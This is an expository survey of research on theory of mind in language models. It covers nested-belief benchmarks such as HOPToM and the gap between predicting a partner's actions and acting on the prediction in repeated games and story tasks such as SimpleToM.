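Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, suspected that people were following only part of the chain. They took a nine-layer statement about three housemates and a shopping list, and wrote out the 16 shorter statements you get by starting at either end and stopping early. The full statement was false, and so were 14 of the 16 shorter ones.

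They therefore wrote stories in which stopping early usually gives a wrong answer. In one, Peter leaves a drawing in a little box and goes indoors. While Mum, Dad and Gran watch, Mary hides it behind a bush. The adults then see the wind blow it under the car, but Mary doesn't. Mum goes inside. Dad tells Mary to put the drawing in the kitchen, but on the way Gran suggests the study. Mary then meets Peter, and they put it on a shelf in the living room instead. After Mary leaves, Peter hides it in his bedroom. Where does Peter think Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is?

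| Part of the chain that the reader follows | Answer |
|---|---|
| Gran | study |
| Dad, Gran | kitchen |
| Mum, Dad, Gran | under the car |
| Mary, Mum, Dad, Gran | behind the bush |
| Peter | bedroom |
| Peter, Mary | living room |
| Peter, Mary, Mum, Dad, Gran | little box |

Two other partial chains, Peter–Mary–Mum and Peter–Mary–Mum–Dad, also lead to the little box. Wilson and colleagues couldn't remove these without making the stories much longer.

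Seventy-six adults read two of the older stories and two new ones. Each story had a fifth-order question with seven possible answers, and people could reread the story while they answered. They got 80% right on the old stories and 17% on the new ones, where guessing would give 14%. These adults had read the old stories first, so they might have been tired, but a second group that read only the new ones scored 15%.

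The new stories have an extra character, and one is much longer, which could explain some of the drop. But the drawing story is about as long as the old ones, and only 7 of 30 people in the second group got it right.

Another group did better, scoring 45%. They could earn £10 for getting everything right, were encouraged to take their time and use pen and paper, and answered easier questions that added one person at a time. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money, the advice and the practice. It shows that some people can solve fifth-order questions if they work at it, so a low score from a quick attempt isn't good evidence of what someone can do, and the same is true of language models.

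### Questions that need a separate event for each layer

You et al. built the HOPToM benchmark to rule out this kind of collapse. Before writing any text, they decided who would see what and who would know about it. Their ten basic plots include secret observation, lies, honest mistakes and people who are in the room but not paying attention. Each plot has ten versions with different names and settings, and each version is written as both a story and a dialogue, for a total of 200 texts.

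Each text comes with five "certified" questions, one for each order from first to fifth, which the researchers checked for full effective order. It also has four control questions with two to five layers. Most controls have collapsed layers, and the rest have full effective order but the same answer as an easier question. A solver that does much better on the controls than on certified questions of the same length is probably taking shortcuts.

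Under direct prompting, where a model gives its answer without reasoning first, four models averaged 73.5% on first-order certified questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones. GPT-6 Sol fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. The other three (Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) scored between 14.5% and 17.0% on fourth-order questions.

Much of this drop comes from having the models answer without reasoning first. With extended reasoning turned on, they averaged 60.5% at fourth order. The low first-order scores also suggest that nesting isn't the only difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only 60.0% of these questions right under direct prompting, although they involve just one person's belief.

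The answer format also matters, at least for one model. Models normally write their own answers in HOPToM. When You and colleagues offered seven options instead, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 34.0% to 92.4% on all the questions about the stories, and from 35.2% to 89.2% on the certified ones. Gemini 3 Flash gained about ten points, GPT-6 Sol's score hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell.

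You et al. point out that answer options can give a model clues and let it rule out wrong answers. That seems a weak explanation for such a large jump, because the wrong options are other places from the same story and can include the answers to shorter prefixes. Whatever the cause, Claude's 16.0% on fourth-order questions doesn't show that it can't work out the nested beliefs.

The researchers also ran a pilot in which 20 people answered questions about three of the stories. At fourth order, people got 4 of 60 certified answers right (6.7%) and 25 of 60 control answers right (41.7%). This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that people do well when a partial chain is enough. But the participants couldn't reread the stories, so the low scores partly reflect memory. With only three stories, one confusing question can also shift the result considerably. People did worse on second-order certified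 questions (31.7%) than on third-order ones (58.3%), which suggests that a confusing question did affect the scores. The pilot doesn't show that models are better than people at nested beliefs, because the models had the text in front of them.

The models' results on the controls were mixed. GPT-6 Sol did somewhat better on the controls at fourth order, but the other three models did badly on both kinds of question. Two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, did clearly better on the controls at second, third and fourth order.

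### Models often answer a shorter question

GPT-4 made errors when it simplified Hi-ToM's questions. For example, when asked where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is, it gave the place where Jack last saw it. You et al. found the same kind of error in Gemma and Qwen3. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's were correct answers to a shorter prefix of the question.

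A model can still get some certified questions right by making this mistake, because two questions can have the same answer even at full effective order. You et al. divided the certified questions with two or more layers into those a shortcut could solve and those it couldn't. Gemma got 64% of the first group right and Qwen3 got 56%, but each got only 10% of the second. This is strong evidence that these two models rely on shortcuts when they answer directly.

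To see which parts of the story the models used, the researchers blocked them from attending to one paragraph at a time as they answered. They then measured, in nats, how much less likely the original answer became. A drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7, and a drop of 12 divides it by more than 100,000.

When the models answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that settles the full question lowered the answer's score by 16.7 nats in Gemma and 12.1 in Qwen3. Hiding a paragraph that settles only a shorter prefix of the question lowered it by 0.5 and 0.2. When a model wrongly gave the answer to a shorter prefix, hiding the paragraph that settles that prefix usually had the largest effect, and hiding the one that settles the full question made almost no difference. These errors therefore come from using the evidence for a different question, not from forgetting a detail at the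 last step.

When the models answered correctly, they needed the one paragraph that settles the full question. Hiding the paragraphs for the layers in between had little effect, even when the researchers hid all of them at once. The models might have found the right paragraph by working through the layers internally or in some other way.

Another experiment looked for signs that the model works through the layers of belief. The researchers took pairs of third-order questions that differ in one name and copied the model's internal activity at that name from one question into the other, a technique called activation patching. If the model passed information along the chain from person to person, copying the activity at the other names should also have changed the answer, but it had little effect. Information about each person seemed to go straight from their name to the end of the prompt, where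 the model produces its answer. You et al. caution that this doesn't rule out nested representations elsewhere in the model.

### Handing the nesting to a procedure

If models tend to stop partway through the reasoning, one remedy is to have them follow a complete procedure. *TimeToM* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the model number the events and list which ones each character was aware of. Suppose John is present for events 1 to 7, but Bob leaves at event 5. The celery starts in a basket, moves to a box at event 4 and is on a table by event 7. To answer "Where does John think Bob looks for the celery?", the method takes the events both men know about, 1 to 5, and works out where Bob thinks the celery is after event 5. The answer is the box. This turns a second-order question into a first-order one, and it raised GPT-4's accuracy on ToMi's second-order questions from 65.5% to 94.5%.

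The method has a weakness when one person knows something the other doesn't. The list of events two people share is the same whichever of them comes first in the question. But if Amy secretly watches Ben, what she thinks he thinks differs from what he thinks she thinks, and a list of shared events can't capture that difference.

*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RecToM, a method that first makes a version of the story containing only what the outermost person knows. It then uses that version to make one for the next person, and so on. The model then answers from the final version as if the question were about plain facts. With RecToM, GPT-5.4 correctly answered all 400 of the Hi-ToM questions that Lei and colleagues selected, compared with 77.8% using ordinary chain of thought.

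You et al. got only 79.2% with RecToM and GPT-6 Sol on Hi-ToM. Part of the gap may come from the conflicting answer keys, which made a perfect score impossible for them. You et al. also turned extended reasoning off, whereas Lei et al. used GPT-5.4's default setting, which includes some. A perfect score on Hi-ToM would be weak evidence about deep nesting anyway, because few of its questions have full effective order.

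HopTrace, You and colleagues' own method, splits the work differently. A language model reads the story once and writes out the perspective records. An ordinary program then takes each prefix of the question and searches back through the records for the latest record that settles that prefix. The program restarts from the end of the story for every prefix, because the right event for one layer isn't always earlier than the event for the previous layer. The table gives the average accuracy of the same four models on HOPToM's certified questions about stories, without extended reasoning.

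| Method | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| TimeToM | 72.5% | 67.5% | 45.8% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| RecToM | 74.5% | 64.8% | 49.0% | 45.0% | 41.3% |
| HopTrace | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% |

TimeToM and RecToM help at fourth and fifth order but do worse than plain chain of thought on the easiest questions. HopTrace does best from third order up. It used about 4,200 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per story, against 86,000 for TimeToM and 165,000 for RecToM, because it processes each story only once to answer all the questions about it. With extended reasoning, HopTrace raised the average at fourth order from 60.5% to 83.2%.

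HopTrace has an advantage on this benchmark because its program applies the same rules that You and colleagues used to define the right answers. When they gave it correct records for 90 questions, it got all of them right, as expected. With records written by the models, it got 73.1% right. The remaining errors therefore come from the models misreading who saw what.

HopTrace also did better than the other methods on Hi-ToM, scoring 87.6% with two of the models, so its advantage isn't limited to You and colleagues' own stories. But the high scores don't show that the models can resolve nested beliefs themselves, because HopTrace combines a model with a program that does that part.

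### What effective order can't settle

Full effective order is a property of a story and a question, and You et al. acknowledge that it doesn't establish how much reasoning a solver has to do. For example, after Amy moves the cake to the cupboard, the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" has full effective order, with $r = 2$. But a solver can answer correctly by ignoring Amy and working out that Ben last saw the cake in the oven.

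This happens because prefixes always start with the outermost person. Effective order therefore doesn't rule out shortcuts that start with the innermost person, which Wilson and colleagues also tried to block. The story could block this shortcut by having Ben find the cake in the cupboard without Amy knowing. Ben would then believe it is in the cupboard, while Amy would still think he believes it is in the oven. When You and colleagues sorted their questions by whether a shortcut could solve them, they did count the innermost person's own belief as a shortcut. The 10% scores on the remaining questions are therefore better evidence than the overall scores.

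The order of events also hints at the answer. In HOPToM's certified questions, each further layer of belief depends on an earlier event, so the answer to a fifth-order question tends to be one of the first places in the story. A model that just names an early location will sometimes be right. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher at fifth order than at fourth, and You and colleagues suggest this shortcut as a reason. They added other events to make the pattern less regular and recommend that future tests vary the order of events.

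None of these questions test a model's ability to decide whether to think about other minds, and how deeply. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, treat this decision as the first step of theory of mind and working out what those minds contain as the second. They argue that written benchmarks don't test the first step because the wording reveals the answer. When they had models name the order of questions from Hi-ToM and FANToM, GPT-4o was almost always right, even though the questions themselves were hard to answer.

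A model can name the depth of a question without reasoning that deeply when it answers, as the errors with shorter prefixes show. But Wagner and colleagues' objection applies to HOPToM too, because each question lists, in order, the people whose beliefs matter. An agent in a shared kitchen has to work out for itself that Ben's belief matters before it decides whether to tell him about the cake.

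## Why is a correct prediction about a partner not enough?

An agent that has worked out what its partner believes or will do next may still choose its own action badly. Riemer and colleagues argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken" because they only check whether a model can predict or describe somebody else, not whether it acts on the prediction.

Psychologists can usually skip checking whether people act on their predictions about others. If a child says that Sally will look in the basket, and the child wants to meet Sally, we expect the child to wait by the basket. People sometimes fail to use what they know about someone else, but they use it often enough that we can infer something about their behaviour from their answers.

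Nobody has shown that the same link holds for language models. The prediction a model gives in reply to one prompt may play no part in what it does in reply to another. Riemer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 could give convincing explanations of its answers that had little to do with how it reached them. FANToM's linked questions exposed a similar inconsistency between one answer and another, and Riemer and colleagues looked for inconsistency between answers and actions.

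### Measuring prediction and play separately

Suppose an agent plays $T$ rounds of a game with a partner. The partner's moves are $a_1, \ldots, a_T$, and the agent's predictions of them are $\hat{a}_1, \ldots, \hat{a}_T$. Riemer and colleagues define the literal theory-of-mind loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Literal}} = D\big(\phi(a_1, \ldots, a_T),\ \phi(\hat{a}_1, \ldots, \hat{a}_T)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ picks out whatever the tester cares about, and $D$ measures how far the predictions are from the truth. $\phi$ can turn moves into something more abstract, such as the beliefs or intentions behind them, so the definition also covers questions like those in the Sally-Anne test. In the experiments, $\phi$ leaves the moves unchanged, and $D$ is the percentage of wrong predictions.

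For functional theory of mind they use regret, which is the reward an agent lost compared with the best possible response to its actual partner:

$$\Delta_{\text{Functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

The agent received $r_t$ in round $t$, and the best response would have received $r_t^{*}$. Dividing the total regret by $T$ gives the regret per round, which is zero for an agent that plays perfectly. The formula doesn't include predictions, so an agent can score well without making one. In complicated tasks, where nobody knows the best response, Riemer and colleagues suggest using the total reward instead, which ranks agents in the same order if they have the same partner and starting point.

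A third quantity, $\Delta_{\text{ToM}}$, connects the other two. It is the regret of an ideal player who is given the model's predictions, trusts them completely, and knows the payoffs. If $\Delta_{\text{ToM}}$ is low while the model's own regret is high, the model played badly even though its predictions were good enough to play well with.

### Playing against someone who always picks Rock

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner who always plays Rock, the best reply is Paper, which earns 1 point every round. A player who picks at random wins, ties and loses equally often, averaging 0. Random play therefore has a regret of 1.0 per round, or 100 points over 100 rounds.

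In early experiments, Riemer and colleagues found that common open models kept choosing the three moves in Rock, Paper, Scissors about equally often. They then ran 100-round games in which the partner always made the same move, whether Rock, Paper or Scissors. Each prompt included the record of earlier rounds, from which a person would notice the pattern within a few rounds.

The comparison is a simple learning program that keeps a table of what happened after each pair of moves. It doesn't know the payoffs at the start, so it has to lose some points trying out moves.

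| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret of an ideal player using the same predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Llama 2 70B (before chat training) | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |

Llama 2 70B Chat predicted its partner's move more than 90% of the time but played only slightly better than chance. An ideal player with the same predictions would have lost about 12 points in 100 rounds, while Llama lost about 86. Mixtral did better, but its regret was still more than six times the simple learner's.

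At all three sizes of Llama 2, the chat version predicted slightly worse than the original model and played slightly better. Riemer and colleagues think this is because a language model first learns to continue text, which is close to prediction, while chat training pushes it towards making decisions. The differences in regret are within the margin of error, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### Telling the model what its partner will do

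Giving a model its own prediction about its partner does not ensure that it plays well. Riemer and colleagues put Mixtral's prediction into the prompt before asking it for a move. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time, but Mixtral's regret was 0.643, compared with 0.119 for an ideal player using the same predictions.

They then removed the need to predict by telling Llama 3 70B Instruct which move its partner was about to make, a method they call oracle prompting. They also added two games. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. If both pick the first option, the model gets 10 points and its partner gets 7. If both pick the second, the scores are reversed, and if they pick differently, both get nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 8 points if they cooperate and 5 if they defect. If only one defects, that player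 gets 10 and the other gets 0. The partner again made the same move in every round.

The table gives the regret per round. The random-play row follows from the payoffs, assuming that each kind of partner is equally likely.

| What the model had | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and history | 0.444 | 1.391 | 0.996 |
| Also the partner's next move | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
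| Also an instruction to maximise its points | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| The same, but no payoffs | 0.103 | 0.883 | 0.241 |
| The partner's next move, but no history | 1.275 | 2.060 | 0.206 |
| *Random play* | 1.0 | 4.25 | 1.75 |
| *Simple learner, told nothing* | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |

Llama 3 was given the partner's next move, the payoffs and an instruction to maximise its points, but it still did worse than a program that started with no information. A wrong move in Rock, Paper, Scissors scores 1 or 2 points less than the best move, so a regret of 0.153 means that Llama 3 chose wrongly in roughly 8% to 15% of rounds. That error rate isn't terrible, but choosing correctly only required looking up one line of the rules.

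Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to reasoning over a long prompt. This fits the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the model did much better when given only the payoffs or only the history than when given both. It doesn't fit Rock, Paper, Scissors, where removing the history made the prompt far shorter but made the model play worse than random. (The paper's label for this row suggests that the history was added, but the text describes removing it.) The moves in these games had neutral names, J, F and B, so without a history the model had to work out from the payoffs which move beats which. Apparently it couldn't, and had been relying on which moves had won before. If so, at least part of its problem was reading a payoff table, which has little to do with reasoning about other minds.

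### Good play with poor predictions

A model can also play well while predicting its partner's moves poorly. Riemer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. Against partners who always made the same move in Rock, Paper, Scissors, its regret was 0.074, about the same as the simple learner's. Yet it correctly predicted only 63.7% of the moves, and an ideal player who trusted those predictions would have had a regret of 0.544.

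Riemer and colleagues call the pattern "bizarre" and suggest that training a model to reason may damage its ability to predict. A simpler way to play well, without predicting anybody, is to keep choosing whatever has been winning, as the simple learner does. The DeepSeek model also had an advantage over Llama 3 because its moves had their usual names, and it would have known from its training that paper beats rock.

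The DeepSeek model played well with some partners, but not with a tit-for-tat player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Cooperating with this partner earns 8 points a round, while defecting earns 10 points once and then 5 a round for as long as both keep defecting. DeepSeek predicted 88.9% of the partner's moves but still failed badly. The exact size of its regret, the points lost per round compared with the best possible play, is unreliable because the paper reports a figure larger than the roughly 3 points a round that the worst possible play would lose. Llama 3 also failed, with a regret between 2.4 and 2.8 under every prompt tested, which is close to the worst possible.

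Tit-for-tat also shows why even a perfect prediction of a partner's next move may not be enough. In any single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so an agent that looks only one move ahead will always defect. To see why it should cooperate, it has to predict how its partner will *react* to what it does now.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied how this failure develops. They used a smaller model from the same DeepSeek family and a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs. The opponent followed one of five fixed strategies, and the prompt showed the last ten rounds. They stopped the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked it to identify the opponent's strategy and choose its own move.

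Against tit-for-tat, reasoning made the model's play worse. The probability it gave to the best action fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% afterwards. After several rounds of mutual defection, the model tended to conclude that its opponent always defects. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up wrong about tit-for-tat, it had earlier reached the right answer and then abandoned it. When it kept the right answer, it usually cooperated.

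This suggests a different problem from the one in the Rock, Paper, Scissors results, because the model did act on its belief, but the belief was wrong. The mistake was partly understandable, since after both players have defected for ten rounds, tit-for-tat looks exactly like a player who always defects. The model could have told them apart by cooperating once, because tit-for-tat would then cooperate in the next round.

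Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found that a model could play well while misjudging its opponent. Against an opponent who moved at random, the model identified the opponent's strategy correctly only 26% of the time but gave the best action a probability of 87%. It tended to defect when unsure, and defecting happens to be the best reply to a random player.

### Do newer models have the same gap?

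Riemer and colleagues tested models released between 2023 and early 2025, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues used one that is no newer. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, made a similar comparison on more recent models. In their repeated games, the payoffs were random numbers and the opponent chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. They asked each model to estimate those probabilities and also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read an estimate from the model's internal activity. They then calculated whether the best reply to the estimate would have earned more than the model's own play.

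For three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B), the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. The pattern was the same for the models' stated beliefs. The gain would have been very small in some of these games, but it would often have been substantial. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and perfect play, and replying to the probe's estimate would have covered nearly all the rest.

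Some of the loss came from the letters used to name the actions. Llama often gave action A a probability above 90% when A was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. Swapping the labels showed that Llama preferred the letter A rather than the first option. A model with this habit can play badly even when it predicts its opponent correctly.

The gap was much smaller for GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Best replies to its stated beliefs would have earned more in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. Sobotka and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which mostly lacked the preference for a letter, but they made the payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini. The large gaps of 2023 are therefore poor evidence about how the best models of late 2026 would play such simple games.

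### Did the models have one prediction to use?

The way Riemer and colleagues asked for predictions makes their first results look more dramatic than they are. To get a prediction, they gave the model a record of the earlier rounds and had it complete the next line, which broke off just before the partner's move. After dozens of lines that all end in "Rock", a model can do this by repeating the pattern. To get the model's own move, they asked it which option it would choose, a task much less like ordinary text completion.

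When they posed both as questions, Mixtral's accuracy in Rock, Paper, Scissors fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. The gap was much smaller, because its regret was 0.881 and an ideal player using its predictions would have had 0.606. With chain of thought, its accuracy was 33.5%, no better than guessing, but its regret was 0.648, lower than with random play.

Mistral Large 2, a stronger model, predicted 91.1% of moves when asked in the question format. Its regret was 0.181, close to the 0.133 it would have had by playing the best response to its predictions. In the Battle of the Sexes, the gap was still wide, at 1.955 compared with 0.575. Different prompts therefore explain only some of the mismatch.

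These figures weaken the claim that Mixtral *knew* what its partner would do and ignored it. The model may never have had a stable prediction, only a tendency to complete one kind of sentence correctly. That would still make belief questions unreliable. If rewording a question can cut a model's accuracy by 37 points, a right answer to one wording is weak evidence of what the model will use when it acts.

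### Is playing at random a mistake?

One could argue that the models played Rock, Paper, Scissors correctly. Choosing each move a third of the time is the game's Nash equilibrium, so if both players do it, neither can gain by switching. It is also the safest strategy, because no opponent can exploit it. A researcher who thinks AI systems should aim for equilibrium play could see Llama's even mixture of moves as a success.

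Riemer and colleagues accept equilibrium play as the right aim when every player is an AI that plays optimally. They reject it for agents that deal with people or imperfect AI systems, because it gives up whatever an agent could gain by adapting to its actual partner. I find the oracle results a better answer, because a player who already knows the opponent's next move has nothing to guard against.

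A low score can also reflect kindness rather than confusion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that cooperates with a partner who always cooperates loses 2 points a round by this measure, though many people would call its behaviour decent. The basic prompts listed the payoffs but didn't tell the model to maximise its points. Adding that instruction lowered Llama 3's regret in all three games. Rock, Paper, Scissors is a clearer test because one player's win is always the other's loss.

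Another objection is that some uses need only predictions. A manager who asks a model how a client will react to an offer, and then decides what to do, may not care whether the model could negotiate. Riemer and colleagues agree that literal theory of mind is enough in such cases. They add that people usually want a recommendation too, and that people decide how far to trust an AI with decisions partly by how well they expect it to act. A high score on belief questions can mislead people making that judgment.

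Riemer and colleagues also concede that further training would easily teach a model to win these games. But most services don't retrain the model for each user, so it has to adapt to a new person from the text in its prompt.

### When does a task require adapting to a partner?

An agent can have low regret without adapting to anyone if the same behaviour works with every partner. Riemer and colleagues therefore propose a way to measure how much a task depends on who the partner is. Draw two partners at random, $\pi'$ and $\pi''$. Find the best response to the first, $\pi'^{*}$, and calculate its regret when it plays with the second. The measure is the average over many such pairs and over the task's starting points $s$:

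$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\,\pi',\,\pi''}\left[\frac{\Delta_{\text{Functional}}(s, \pi'^{*}, \pi'', T)}{T}\right]$$

Suppose the first partner in Rock, Paper, Scissors always plays Rock, so the best response is Paper. Paper has a regret of 0 if the second partner also plays Rock, 1 if the second plays Paper (a tie instead of a win) and 2 if the second plays Scissors (a loss instead of a win). The average is 1.0, the same as for random play, so the task rewards adapting. The same calculation gives an average regret of 4.25 for the Battle of the Sexes.

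The paper's own measure gives zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners who always make the same move. Defecting is the best reply both to a partner who always cooperates and to one who always defects, so an agent that ignores its partner can play perfectly. By that measure, the single-move Prisoner's Dilemma results aren't evidence about theory of mind. Adding tit-for-tat to the possible partners changes this, because the agent then has to find out whether cooperating will score higher than defecting.

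A high value on this measure shows that partners differ in ways that matter, but not necessarily in what they believe. A partner who always plays Rock has no beliefs that the agent needs to track, and the simple learner beats most of the language models by counting and remembering rewards. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by performance, not by what happens inside the agent. On a stricter view, their games test adaptation to someone's habits, which is only part of what people usually mean by theory of mind.

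The games also don't test higher-order theory of mind. Both players see every move, so they know the same things about past rounds, and the fixed partners don't act on beliefs about what the agent believes. Riemer and colleagues recommend richer games such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. A player's guess about its own cards depends on why a teammate chose a particular hint, and the team's score shows whether the player used that guess well.

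## Can prompting close the gap between stating a belief and using it?

Prompting can close most of the gap on short written stories, but the most effective prompts specify which belief the model should consider. In the repeated matrix games, models often predicted a partner's move and then failed to use the prediction. Similarly, in stories that test applied theory of mind, a model can correctly identify what a character knows and then be wrong about what she will do.

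### Three questions about mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test of this kind. In one story, Mary takes a tube of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside off a supermarket shelf and goes to the till. The model has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable. Mary can't see into the tube, so the correct answers are that she doesn't know, that she will pay, and that paying is reasonable.

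The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks, so a model has to work that out from ordinary facts, such as that a Pringles tube isn't transparent. Language models wrote 3,600 of these two-sentence stories, and Gu and colleagues built the benchmark from the 1,147 that three human checkers all accepted. The stories are about things like second-hand goods with hidden faults and private files on locked devices.

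The table shows the accuracy of six of the 21 models they tested. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
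| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in the comparison, so the scores don't show how the best models of late 2026 would do.

A model that was confused about the last question would score about 50%. Llama scored 10%, so it nearly always called the character's action unreasonable, as if she knew everything the reader knows. Gu and colleagues tried several rewordings of the question on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the large Llama model, but no model scored above 30% with any of them.

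The near-perfect scores on the first question are weak evidence that models track what the main character knows, because the character is unaware in every story and a model that always answers "no" gets 100%. This might explain why Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on awareness while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. Gu and colleagues left out stories in which the character knows the truth, for the same reason that Dennett wanted Sally's belief to be false. But including some stories in which Mary has seen the mould would have exposed a model that always says "no".

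### Which prompts help?

Gu and colleagues tried several ways to help the model. The simplest was to tell it to think step by step. Another was to remind it of the awareness question and its own answer by including both in the prompt before the next question. A third prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and told the model to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of.

| Help | Next action, GPT-4o | Next action, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reasonable?, GPT-4o | Reasonable?, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
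|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 67.0% | 15.3% | 24.9% |
| Think step by step | 62.8% | 77.2% | 39.2% | 39.4% |
| Reminder | 82.8% | 96.9% | 42.2% | 84.1% |
| Step by step, thinking about awareness | 87.4% | 92.7% | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| Reminder and thinking about awareness | 93.5% | 96.9% | 94.7% | 96.5% |

A vaguer instruction to consider everyone's mental state hardly changed either model's scores.

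General reasoning isn't enough, as one of GPT-4o's answers shows. In the example, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with it. The model had to predict whether the neighbour would offer to help carry it or keep away and call animal control. GPT-4o chose animal control. Its step-by-step reasoning was that the neighbour would be worried about safety, but it didn't consider whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

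The scores in the last row suggest that the stories are fair and the models can answer the questions. The reminder contains only facts the model has already produced. But the tester chose to ask about Mary and the mould, which directs the model's attention to them.

### Finding the belief that matters

*How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can find the relevant belief. It converts about 500 ToMi stories into a task called Thinking for Doing (T4D). In one story, Owen leaves before Nathan moves a suit from a cupboard to a basket. Both men plan to use the suit soon. The model has to choose who would benefit most from being given information. The answer is Owen, because he thinks the suit is still in the cupboard.

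GPT-4 got 93% of the original ToMi questions right but only 50% of the T4D questions. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing would score 50% on ToMi and 26% on T4D. After adjusting for this, GPT-4 still covered 86% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on ToMi and only 32% on T4D.

Models did much better when they were told either the belief itself ("Owen will look for the suit in the cupboard") or that the information was about an item's location. Telling them that the cupboard and the basket were in the same room made little difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly to find the right inference among all those they could make. This supports Wagner and colleagues' complaint that a model asked about a belief doesn't have to take the first step of theory of mind itself.

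The hint about location also suggests a more mundane explanation, that the question didn't make clear what information was available. But people had no trouble with it. Zhou and colleagues gave about 80 of the stories to 20 people, and at least 17 agreed on each one.

A prompt can also help without pointing to a particular belief. Zhou and colleagues asked models to predict what might happen to each character next, and then to consider which action would help with the predicted problems. This raised GPT-4's score from 50% to 71%, still well below the human score of about 90%.

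DialToM removes the search by giving the model the speaker's mental-state profile. Yadav and colleagues took the conversations from counselling, emotional support and attempts at persuasion. GPT-5 identified speakers' mental states 93% to 95% of the time when it could read the conversation. Given only the profile, it picked the right continuation 15% to 17% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the other 13 models also scored near or below chance. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, at 80% to 87%.

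If the benchmark is sound, finding the right belief isn't the only obstacle. But scores below chance suggest that something about the wrong answers makes models choose them. GPT-4o wrote these answers to resemble the real continuation. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score on the counselling questions rose from 15% to 95%. They argue that the harder version forces models to reason about mental states, because a model can't answer by matching topics. The low scores could also occur because several continuations fit the profile and only one is what people actually said.

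The human check is too small to settle this. A professional counsellor got all 20 sampled questions right, and an expert co-author of the paper got 80%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. There is no useful baseline for ordinary people, because crowd workers didn't attempt the continuation task and scored between 24% and 32% on the supposedly easier task of identifying mental states.

Yadav and colleagues also pasted Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning into the prompt of a smaller model, Mistral 24B, whose score on the counselling questions rose from 6% to 60%. GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. They take the Gemini result as a sign that its skill can transfer to weaker models. They had masked the answer letters, but the text still included Gemini's explanation of which continuations to rule out, so Mistral may have just adopted Gemini's answer.

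### Missing capacity or unused competence?

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) gives two possible explanations for why a model states a belief correctly but then fails to use it. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to behaviour (missing capacity), in which case a better model is needed. Or it may have the relevant knowledge but not apply it without help (unused competence), in which case it needs better prompting.

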